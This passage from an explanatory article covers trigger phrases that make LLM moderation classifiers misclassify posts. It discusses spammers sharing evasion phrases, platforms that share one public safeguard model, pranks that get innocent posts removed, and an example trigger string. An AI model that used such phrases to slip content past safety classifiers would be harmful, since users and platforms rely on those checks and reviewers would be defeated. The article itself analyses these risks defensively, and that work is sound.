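Meta uses its reviewers' labels to refine its classifiers, so a post containing a trigger phrase can help train the next version if a reviewer catches it. If the phrase keeps such posts from reaching reviewers, Meta has no reviewer labels for them to use in retraining.

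Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers check what it would have done to current posts. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it will reveal a weakness to trigger phrases only if somebody is already using them or the testers insert some.

### Reuse across platforms

A spammer who finds a working phrase can share it as easily as a link. The recipient doesn't need to understand language models or have a graphics processor, and can reuse the phrase for free. Even at the 7% rate in the earlier example, about 70 of every 1,000 attempted posts would appear online. Coded spellings spread the same way, but each one disguises only a particular word.

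The risk is greatest where many sites build on one public model. Large companies can afford private models and several layers of checks. Maginative describes ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, as building open tools for platforms without access to commercial moderation systems. Shared tools could greatly improve moderation on these platforms. But if a short phrase could make one of the models misclassify content, every site using that model might be vulnerable, including those with few reviewers and little account data.

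Sites that share a model would not all be equally vulnerable, since the wording of a site's policy might matter as much as the wording of a template. A site with its own policy and additional training could resist a phrase that fools another site's classifier. The people who maintain the shared model are still well placed to search for triggers before each release.

### Wrongful removals

Triggers can also hurt people who post nothing harmful. A prankster could circulate a friendly message for others to copy that contains a phrase that makes classifiers label it hateful. Everyone who shared it would risk having their post removed. Attacks through comments on an article create a similar risk for its author.

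Someone who copies a news report from a web page may accidentally include the labels of a video player. If Xu and colleagues are right that such labels cause their triggers' effect, a classifier could misclassify an innocent post without an attacker being involved. A platform that deleted every post containing "Videos Loading Replay" would remove posts by people who copied the phrase by accident, as well as posts warning others about it. Sending posts that contain the phrase to a reviewer would be safer.

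That depends on having enough reviewers. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest disclosure, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays accounts that Meta employees gave the Guardian. They said that some teams had shrunk by half, that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal corrected.

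Meta disputes this account. It says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. The first figure is relative, so if human reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts, the systems would wrongly remove 87 in the same conditions. Meta's statement does not break these figures down by language, although Facebook's overturn rates differed by a factor of four between languages.

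Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled the false positives in its automated moderation in late 2025. A hasty update against a new trigger phrase could have the same effect, so a platform should first run the update without letting it act on posts, and check which ordinary posts it would remove.
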